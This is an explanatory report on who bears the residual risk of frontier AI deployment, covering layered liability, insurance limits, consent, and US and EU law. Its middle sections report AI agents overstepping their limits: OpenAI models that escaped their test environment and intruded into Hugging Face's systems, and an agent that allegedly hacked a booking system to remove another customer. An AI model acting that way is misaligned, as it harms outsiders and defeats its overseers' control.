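# Who bears the residual risk of frontier AI deployment, and who consented to it

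## What is residual risk, and on whom can it fall?

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and deploy them to write software, answer questions and carry out tasks on computers. Before deployment, the companies test the models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, which make harm less likely but do not rule it out. If harm occurs, the loss can fall on the developer, an insurer, a government, or the people harmed, some of whom may never have used an AI model.

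### Models, deployment and the risk that remains

What counts as frontier AI depends partly on how the term is defined. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats it as particularly capable general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also goes by capability, and sets no fixed threshold because the boundary moves as the technology does. Lawmakers have preferred a threshold that a company can check in advance. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on transparency for frontier developers, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities" from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.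 Such thresholds are easy to apply, but they miss models that reach the same abilities with less computation. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

Deployment here means using a model, whether the developer releases it to customers or uses and tests it internally. California's statute defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party. Internal use matters because developers often run models with fewer restraints. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes companies giving their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, on the reasoning that employees are known and the environment is controlled. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), internal models are also more capable than public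 ones, often have access to security controls and training infrastructure, and get little outside scrutiny. Internal use can still harm outsiders. An OpenAI model under internal test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public cannot obtain those summaries under the state's public records law.

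*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $1 million a year. A safeguard that cuts the chance to one in ten thousand leaves a residual risk of $100,000 a year in expected loss, but the loss is still $1 billion if the event happens.

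In the tradition of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate), a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that frontier developers implicitly make the same decision when they publish safety documents or move a model to a higher security level. The risk owner is not necessarily the one who suffers the harm. NIST states that residual risk directly affects end users and "affected individuals and communities". It asks providers to document the risk so that end users know what they are taking on, but this does little for people who have no reason to read the documentation.

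### Costs outside the price

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people outside the transaction and that its price doesn't include. The price of a monthly subscription to an AI model may cover the chips, the electricity and the engineers' salaries but leave out the risk that another subscriber uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, even though the hospital had no part in setting that price.

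Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, bases an analysis of insurers on a similar division, between product accidents and accidents outside the product. Customers harmed by a product can buy elsewhere, so a company has a reason to take care beyond the threat of lawsuits. Market pressure does much less to prevent a catastrophic accident whose victims were never customers, because they have no business to take elsewhere. Trout argues for compulsory insurance and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so that recommendation deserves more suspicion than the analysis of market pressure, which is ordinary economics.

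An uncovered loss is the part of a loss that no developer, insurer, pool or government pays, so the victims bear it. This is narrower than an externality. If a government compensates the hospital in full, the hospital has no uncovered loss, but there is still an externality because taxpayers bear a cost that the subscription price doesn't include.

### The order in which payers meet a loss

Arrangements for large losses usually divide the payers into layers. Each layer pays up to a limit, and the next covers the excess. The developer pays first, then its insurer, then an industry pool that rival developers pay into, then the government, and finally the victims.

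Take an invented case in which a faulty AI agent destroys the records of a chain of clinics, at a cost of $10 million. The developer has agreed to pay the first $1 million, which leaves $9 million. Its insurance policy pays the next $4 million, leaving $5 million. The pool pays $2 million and a government scheme $1 million. The remaining $2 million is the uncovered loss, and the clinics bear it. The same limits give very different results for a smaller or a larger accident:

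| Payer, in order | Limit | Loss of $3 million | Loss of $10 million | Loss of $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Insurer | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Industry pool | $2 million | 0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Government | $1 million | 0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Victims | No limit | 0 | $2 million | $22 million |

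If *L* is the loss and *C* is the sum of all the payers' limits (here $8 million), the uncovered loss is *L* − *C* when *L* is larger than *C*, and zero otherwise. Tripling the loss from $10 million to $30 million therefore multiplies the victims' share by eleven, from $2 million to $22 million. Only the victims' share has no upper limit. Kierans and colleagues observe that the legal cap on liability for American nuclear accidents limits what the industry owes without limiting the harm.

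The table also makes three simplifying assumptions. The first is that the developer is liable; if a court finds otherwise, the developer, its insurer and probably the pool pay nothing. The second is that the developer's share stops at $1 million. Without a legal cap, victims could pursue the company's other assets until it is judgment-proof, meaning that it owes more in damages than it can pay. The third is that every layer exists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sketches similar layers for AI catastrophes but labels them hypothetical. They are modelled on American nuclear power, where insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is the backstop.

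How much of the risk insurers bear also depends on the kind of loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI risks into four tiers: those that policies expressly cover; those that older policies, written without AI in mind, may cover because they don't mention it; those that insurers now exclude; and those outside conventional private insurance altogether. Insurers prefer losses that are accidental and independent of one another. Risks in the last tier fit one or both of these conditions poorly. For instance, a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day.

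A government may end up paying for losses it never promised to cover. Trout and colleagues call it the de facto insurer of last resort, because no government can credibly commit in advance to refusing help after a disaster. Victims cannot count on that help as they could on a written backstop, which is a promise to pay losses above what private payers cover. A developer that expects a rescue may also take less care.

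### Who is exposed

One person can be a shareholder, a customer and a bystander at once, but each position offers something different. The table shows the usual case for each.

| Group | Shares in the benefits? | Can refuse? | Can sue? | Can be paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors and staff | Yes, through returns and wages | Yes, by not investing or by resigning | Yes, for instance over misleading disclosures or breaches of employment law | Partly; shareholders come last if the company fails |
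| Customers | Yes, through use | Mostly, unless an employer or supplier chooses for them | Yes, within the limits of their contract | Often, for ordinary losses |
| Non-users at home | Indirectly, through cheaper goods or new medicines | No, though they can vote | Yes, if they can show who caused the harm and why that party is liable | Up to what the liable party and other payers have |
| Residents of other countries | Unevenly | No, and they have no vote where the developer is based | Sometimes, after disputes about which court and which law | With more difficulty, especially if they must enforce a judgment abroad |
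| Future people | Possibly a great deal | No | Not while the decision is being made | Only if someone sets resources aside for them |

Investors get the fullest warning. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that losses could exceed insurers' capacity (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Limited liability also protects shareholders, who as a rule can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Others bear any damages the company cannot pay.

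Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits the harms its products could cause everyone else. Chakravorti keeps a register of AI harms, with 103 entries, and writes that the people in it bore these harms "mostly without consent or return". The omission is consistent with the purpose of a prospectus, which is to inform investors. The public gets some information too, because California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. But an investor who dislikes the prospectus can decline to invest, while a bystander who dislikes the safety summary has nothing to withhold. Investors who sell all their shares and engineers who resign also remain exposed to the same risks as bystanders.

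Customers and non-users in the United States can both go to court. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo et al., 2024) sets out the main routes in American law. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the party was careless, can apply to the seller of a defective product or to someone engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity. An employer is also liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, and courts might extend this rule to AI agents acting for a user. Non-users may struggle to recover damages when someone deliberately misuses a model. The person who misused it is liable, but a terrorist group that built a weapon with its help will either have too little money to pay its victims or keep its money out of the court's reach. The victims' right to sue is then useful only if they can also hold the developer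 liable.

Residents of other countries face these difficulties across a national border. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting and sharing AI incidents. A victim abroad may have trouble finding out which model was involved, let alone suing its maker.

### Losses that money can and cannot repair

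Payment works best when the loss is financial. After a data breach, money can pay to rebuild systems, replace stolen funds and compensate people for the time they spend securing their accounts. But it cannot make a leaked medical record private again, so the same incident can also cause a loss that money cannot repair.

Death is the clearest case of a loss beyond repair. Economists do assign dollar values to it. Trout and colleagues, for example, put the direct loss of life in the attacks of September 11, 2001 at $14 billion. Such a figure can guide spending on prevention, and compensation can keep a family housed, but neither helps the person who died. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets separate thresholds for human harm and property damage instead of converting deaths into dollars. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does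 more than $1 billion of damage to property.

If humanity went extinct, no victim would be left to compensate and no insurer or government would be left to pay, so the entire loss would be uncovered whatever the limits were. Anyone who wants the developer to bear the cost of this risk therefore has to charge for it beforehand. Weil and colleagues propose doing this through larger punitive damages, including in cases of near misses.

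### Four forms of consent

When money cannot fully compensate people for a harm, it matters more whether they agreed to the risk. Agreement can mean four things, and only evidence of what people have said and done can show whether they have agreed.

- Express consent: a person states, in speech or writing, that they accept a particular risk.
- Tacit consent: others infer acceptance from a person's conduct, such as continuing to use a service after learning of its dangers.
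- Consent by proxy: a representative, such as a parent or an elected legislature, agrees on someone's behalf.
- Hypothetical consent: people would agree under stated conditions, for example if they were well informed, whether or not they have done so.

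## How does harm reach people who never used the model?

A frontier model can harm a non-user, someone who neither uses it nor has a contract with its developer, in three ways. A user may harm a non-user with the model's help. The model may do something nobody asked for and harm a non-user. Or many small uses, each nearly harmless, may together damage something that a lot of people rely on. Which of these happens largely determines whom the victim can seek compensation from.

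### A user harms someone else

Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. That December her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. The estate alleges that ChatGPT was a defective product that reinforced the son's paranoid delusions and encouraged him to see his mother as a threat. According to the estate, Adams never used ChatGPT. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was training ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

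The claims that followed the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, depend more on what OpenAI knew. The company had banned the shooter's account the year before but had not told the police. It said the account's activity had not met its threshold for a referral, which required signs of credible or imminent planning.

These cases belong to a larger group. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress or a public nuisance, though many of the people harmed were users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Action News Jax reported that the complaint refers to two shootings. The state's attorney general accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

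Someone other than the developer committed the violence in each of these cases, so the plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot contributed to it and, in most cases, that OpenAI was careless. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Anat Lior, another law professor, is more hopeful for victims and points out that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the software. That inference is weaker after a killing, because people also kill without talking to a chatbot. The plaintiffs will probably need the conversations and the company's internal records.

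The user does not always intend the harm. In an Australian case that Axios describes, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Because the agent chose how to pursue the user's goal, a court could reasonably look at both the user and the developer. But the other customer lost only a place in a class, so suing would hardly be worthwhile.

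### A model acts on its own

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test. *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (Zick, 2026) dates the start of the intrusion to around July 11 and its detection by Hugging Face to two or three days later. OpenAI did not publicly identify its models as the source until July 21. In its first account, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, but its later technical report dates that discovery to a week after the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

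Hugging Face therefore had to start cleaning up without knowing who was responsible. It contained the intrusion, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and went to law enforcement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It also had to check whether the intruder had reached data belonging to partners or customers. Commercial AI tools refused to help its staff analyse the intrusion because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company instead reviewed more than 17,000 actions with GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model run on its own servers, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

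A victim in another country might have had further legal duties. HSF Kramer notes that British and European data protection law requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, whether the attacker is a person or a machine. The regulator may then examine the victim's own security. An organisation that never used the model may therefore have to pay for an investigation, legal advice and perhaps a defence of its own conduct because of another company's test.

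Hugging Face has not published a total for these costs, but more is public about OpenAI's. OpenAI staff said they used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips to investigate. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites three infrastructure experts who valued this at $4 million to $15 million, but adds that OpenAI may have moved the computing power from its research budget. OpenAI also paused training for two weeks and adopted safeguards that increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the safeguards were not only a response to this incident, so their whole cost should not be attributed to it.

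The incident also involved other outsiders to a lesser extent. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used accounts on four other services, and said it would notify the owners. Other incidents came to light later, including one at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and others affecting Australian government websites. Taxpayers pay when a government has to secure its websites after such an incident.

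### What Hugging Face asked for and what it got

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the records of what the models did, so that researchers could study them. He also asked for $100 million of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. The $100 million is not an estimate of what the intrusion cost Hugging Face.

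It might also cost OpenAI much less than $100 million. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI sells computing to customers at a 70% margin. If Delangue was using customer prices, the computing could cost OpenAI about $30 million.

OpenAI gave Hugging Face non-financial help. It admitted the company to a programme that gives defenders access to its cyber-capable models, joined the forensic investigation and contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. OpenAI later published its technical report and commissioned an independent one from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. These reports partly meet the request for disclosure, but they are not the full traces. The Next Web reported in July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request, and as of early December 2026 the companies had announced no settlement.

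Delangue called the incident the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, which made it a problem for the whole field. Some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test. The Next Web suggests that, on their account, OpenAI would owe an apology and not a fund. That may be true of a fund for the whole field, but human error would help a victim seeking damages. A negligence claim needs an avoidable mistake like an engineer's error, whereas a failure nobody could have foreseen might leave the victim with no claim.

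Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped to handle the intrusion, with security staff, its own servers and the expertise to run an AI model for the investigation. In November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia was due to buy it for $12.93 billion, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). A chain of clinics would have found it much harder to detect the intrusion, let alone trace it to a developer.

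### The lawsuits and the legal theories

Hugging Face has not sued, but others have taken action. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen attorneys general from other states wrote to Altman. Alabama then opened its own investigation (Alabama Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued in November (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*; Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

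| Who acted, in 2026 | Legal basis | What they want from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen attorneys general, August 3 | Possible breaches of consumer-protection and data-privacy law | Preserve records, protect whistleblowers, and stop tests of this kind until it can control them |
| Alabama, August 24 | The state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer law | Documents and data, under a subpoena |
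| LASST, September 29 | California's unfair competition and computer-access laws | Obey a court order against unauthorised access, including by its agents; no damages |
| California, November 16 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Change its practices, give up profits from them, repay money that others lost, and pay $2,500 per violation |

Only California's suit could send money to victims, and Hugging Face might not receive any. Courts usually order a defendant to repay what it took, and OpenAI did not receive the money Hugging Face spent on staff time and forensic fees. The penalties would go to the government, and their size depends on what the court counts as a violation. California alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. The penalty would be $200,000 for 80 violations, but $42.5 million if the court counted each of the 17,000 actions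 against Hugging Face.

The legal theories differ mainly in what someone at OpenAI must have known. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and Zick observes that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. LASST relies instead on California's law, alleging that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Another California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but LASST must still prove the knowledge it alleges.

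Negligence seems to fit better because it does not require intent. Zick points out that OpenAI deliberately disabled safeguards and then ran the models in an environment that failed to contain them. The company's own report may also help a plaintiff because, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it records that OpenAI saw models leaving their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. A claimant could also try to extend employers' liability to AI agents, but HSF Kramer calls that theory untested.

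OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit" and says California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The second argument has some support, because Anthropic found three unrelated incidents of the same sort when it reviewed its own models, and courts often compare a defendant's precautions with those of its competitors. But a whole industry can be careless, and a company has more reason to expect a problem that its competitors also have.

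### Many small uses damage a shared system

Harm can also build up without any single serious incident. Suppose a chatbot makes it easy to write a formal complaint to a city's housing office. The office receives 100,000 extra complaints in a year, and each takes six minutes to read. That adds 10,000 hours of work, about what five or six people work in a year. If the city hires nobody, tenants with urgent repairs wait longer, including tenants who have never used a chatbot. No user has done anything wrong, and six minutes is too small a loss to sue over. The developer could reasonably reply that some of the complaints were justified and that people could not previously get them written.

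LASST makes a similar argument in its suit. OpenAI and other technology companies had signed a letter urging organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority for their leaders. LASST contends that OpenAI is "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", as Lotz reports, and that this is an unfair business practice. If capable models make attacks cheaper, a school or a small manufacturer may have to spend more on security even if it never buys an AI product and nobody ever attacks it. This extra spending is an externality, and it is almost impossible to recover because the school or manufacturer cannot show which model or developer made it necessary.

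AI can also harm people who never use it by weakening the skills of professionals they depend on. If doctors rely on software to spot disease and get worse at spotting it themselves, their patients are less safe whenever the software is unavailable or wrong. Chakravorti's register of AI harms includes a Polish doctor whose skills eroded in this way. A patient with a missed diagnosis would struggle to prove that software had weakened the doctor's judgement months earlier.

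### How much the Register of AI Risks and Remedies can show

The Register is a wider attempt to record who has borne the harm from AI. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, created it in a research collaboration with the charity Oxfam. As of October 2026, it had 103 entries, drawn from investigations, court proceedings, media coverage and technical reports. The compilers identify who bore the harm from each risk and rank the risks by severity and by how ready the remedies are. A count of accidents would leave out who was harmed, and two accidents of the same size can affect very different people.

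The Register's entries are a poor guide to how often harm happens. An entry appears only if a journalist, court, investigator or technical author noticed the problem, so the Register probably misses harms in places with few reporters and losses too small to pursue. The housing office's slow replies would be unlikely to get in. The Register also doesn't record how many times AI was used, so its 103 entries can't be turned into a rate of harm. A single entry may describe a risk to one person or to many thousands, so the number of entries doesn't measure total harm either.

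The Register's subject is also broader than frontier models. Besides the Polish doctor, Chakravorti mentions a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. The person in the Netherlands was clearly a non-user, but Amnesty International had published on the Dutch algorithm by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Kenyan worker was harmed during a model's development, before its deployment. These examples show that the harms of AI often fall on people with little say over it, but they are weak evidence about how much residual risk today's most capable models put on outsiders.

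Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. The new statement would cover, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Such statements could fill some of the Register's gaps, because companies would know of incidents that never reach a court or a newspaper. The statements would need outside checking, though, since a company has a reason to leave out its worst cases.

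### Benefits to people who never used the model

Non-users also gain from frontier models. Medicine is probably the clearest example, since a drug that researchers find with a model's help can treat patients who have never heard of the model. Cyber defence is another. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, launched in September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidised models, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. If it prevents an attack on a hospital, every patient there benefits. But the size of that commitment is little indication of how much harm the programme will prevent.

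How much credit the developer deserves for such defences depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the alternative is a world without cyber-capable models, part of the benefit only offsets a danger that the models created. But one company could not bring about that world by holding back its own models. HSF Kramer argues that restricting some models achieves little while similarly capable open ones are available, and Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 shows that an open model was already good enough for serious security work. If attackers will have strong models anyway, subsidised defence is a real gain for the hospital. The developer's case is weaker when its models are well ahead of the open ones, because its models then add to what attackers may eventually be able to do.

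The Hugging Face test was meant to measure how dangerous OpenAI's models could be, and outsiders benefit when a developer learns this before release. Stopping such tests altogether would leave everyone less informed. The fifteen attorneys general want OpenAI to show that it can run the tests in a controlled way before it continues them, and did not ask for a permanent ban. That condition seems reasonable, since the benefit of measuring the danger does not depend on exposing another company to it.

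Even when a model's benefits are large, they may go to different people from those it harms. Suppose a model saves a million people $10 each and leaves the chain of clinics in the earlier example with an uncovered loss of $2 million. Society is $8 million better off overall, and the people who gained could pay the clinics in full and still keep $8 each. But the clinics remain $2 million short unless a court, insurer or government collects the money.

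## How much of a catastrophic loss could developers and insurers pay?

Victims can collect money through a court only if they have a legal claim against someone who can pay it. Victims of everyday accidents often do, but victims of a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars may not, because the law gives many of them no claim and the developer may run out of money.

### What American victims have to prove

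Negligence is the usual claim in the United States. For a frontier model, causation is probably harder to prove than carelessness, because the victim has to show that the developer would more likely than not have prevented the harm by taking care.

In a hypothetical type of attack on water companies, 10 of every 100 attempts succeed without a model's help and 15 succeed with it. The model accounts for five of the 15 successes. No single water company can show that its attacker needed the model, because the chance that it did is only one in three. The developer therefore pays for none of the 15 successful attacks, including the five its model added.

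The carelessness and the harm must also be linked closely enough that a court thinks it fair to hold the developer responsible. A criminal's deliberate act can break that link, but usually not if the developer could have foreseen it. Frontier developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and publish many of the results, so they would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

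American courts generally reject negligence claims from strangers whose loss is purely financial, even when they can prove that the defendant's carelessness caused it. If an attack blacks out a city, a shop that loses only a week's sales usually has no claim, though it might if its frozen food spoiled. Lost sales and wages would probably make up much of the cost of a catastrophe, so victims could bear a large part of the loss even if the developer were rich and plainly at fault.

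Even under strict liability, the victim has to prove causation. One basis for strict liability is an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning one that few people carry out and that remains very risky even when everyone takes care, such as blasting with explosives. Millions of people use chatbots, so deployment looks like a common activity. Training a frontier model looks more like blasting, since only a few companies do it. The other basis is a claim that the model is a defective product, but many states judge a product's design by whether a safer one was feasible at a reasonable cost, a test close to negligence. Courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company.

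### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Liability is strict, and bystanders who never used the product can sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can often sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative.

The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the developer rebuts the presumption. Such a rule would reduce the water companies' problem, although a one-in-three chance might still not count as likely.

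But only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the water companies, Hugging Face and the invented chain of clinics could not use it. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, except for property and data used only for professional purposes. A patient injured when an attack shuts down a hospital could sue under the directive, but the hospital would have to rely on its own country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

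Developers also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state concerned has removed this defence. The defence would be hard to use if the developer's own safety report had described the type of failure, but would have a better chance if the type of failure was wholly new, as some failures of frontier models are likely to be.

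The 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. The new directive has no such option. Removing it helps victims only to the extent that the developer can pay.

### Illinois bills on developers' liability

Some American legislators have wanted to narrow victims' claims. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) in February. As introduced, the bill would free the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", which include mass deaths and injuries, if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. Developers that agreed to follow the EU's safety and security requirements, or that made a suitable agreement with a federal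 agency, would count as complying.

OpenAI backed the bill (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). PPC Land, a trade news site, saw this as a shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Supporters' best argument is probably that developers would know in advance what they had to do, and could meet Illinois's requirements by following European or federal rules instead of a different set in every state. The public would also get a safety protocol before any accident, whereas a lawsuit produces documents only afterwards.

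The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. Its conditions reward a developer for publishing a plan, even a poor one. The liability shield is also hard to defend as a way of encouraging care, because a careless developer would remain liable for an accident just below the "critical" threshold but owe nothing for a slightly larger one, unless the victims could prove recklessness.

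The bill stalled and went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, Fortune reported. The measure that advanced did not change liability. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, it would require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report on safety and undergo a yearly outside audit. State agencies would enforce these duties, and the bill gives victims no right to sue over a breach. An audit could still help victims, since evidence that a developer ignored its auditor would support a negligence claim.

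### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that liability can fail to make a company careful even if the law entirely favors the victims. A company cannot lose more than it has, so it treats any larger loss as if it were equal to its assets.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets has a model with a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion loss, and a safeguard would cut that chance to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth $2.5 billion to society (0.5% of $500 billion) but only $0.5 billion to the developer (0.5% of $100 billion), because the developer would be bankrupt after losing the first $100 billion. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, a developer that considers only its own finances would reject it even though society would gain from it.

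More generally, let *L* be the loss, *A* the developer's assets and *d* the amount by which a safeguard reduces the probability of the loss. Society gains from any safeguard that costs less than *d* × *L*. Under strict liability, if *A* is smaller than *L*, the developer buys a safeguard only if it costs less than *d* × *A*. In the example, the developer would reject every safeguard priced between $0.5 billion and $2.5 billion. It would buy the $1 billion safeguard only if it had more than $200 billion of assets.

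Shavell found that negligence can give developers a stronger incentive to take precautions here than strict liability does. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing even if an accident happens, so the safeguard removes its whole expected bill of $1 billion (1% of $100 billion). The developer would therefore buy the safeguard for $0.9 billion under negligence but not under strict liability. This depends on courts noticing that the safeguard was missing. If victims had only an even chance of proving it, the expected bill for going without the safeguard would fall to $0.5 billion, less than the safeguard's price, and the advantage would disappear. If a careful developer does have an accident, its victims bear the entire $500 billion loss.

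Real companies have other reasons to be careful. Managers care about their reputations, and staff may refuse to work on something they think is reckless. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told investors it may delay, restrict or cancel a model's release if test results warrant it, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position. These motives could lead a developer to take more care than it would for financial reasons alone. But competition encourages developers to take less care, and Shavell's result explains why the threat of a larger lawsuit would not make a company more careful once the damages exceed what it owns.

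### What insurers cover

Insurance could add to the $100 billion, but insurers have been moving to exclude AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover, applying to claims that arise from almost any use of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that state insurance commissioners and federal officials step in before these templates become fixed in a second generation of policy forms.

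The exclusions affect victims of companies that use AI as well as victims of developers. Suppose a delivery firm's AI agent wipes a pharmacy's records. If the firm's liability policy excludes AI, the insurer won't pay, and the pharmacy has to collect from the firm itself, which may be small, or try to prove a case against a developer it has never dealt with.

Little is publicly known about the insurance developers have bought. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the real amount was lower. Even the full $300 million would cover 0.06% of a $500 billion loss.

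Anthropic said in its October 2026 S-1 filing that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Nolan reported that the company's warning about insurers' capacity applied to the industry as a whole. According to EconoTimes, the company also doubted whether insurers had the necessary expertise.

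A company selling shares has a legal reason to overstate its risks, since investors can sue over a danger it failed to mention, so the statement does not prove that insurers would refuse. But the size of the industry makes the statement believable. American property and casualty insurers together hold a little over $1 trillion of surplus, the capital that backs every home, car and business policy they have sold. A $500 billion loss would take nearly half of it. Insurers could not commit that much to one developer and still be sure of paying claims after a hurricane.

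Anthropic's insurance policies did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A catastrophic loss would be much larger. The company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of other parties without limit. After a catastrophe, those parties could be claiming from the same assets as the non-users.

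### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic is far richer than most companies that cause accidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash among non-bank companies at the end of June, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Its November IPO raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

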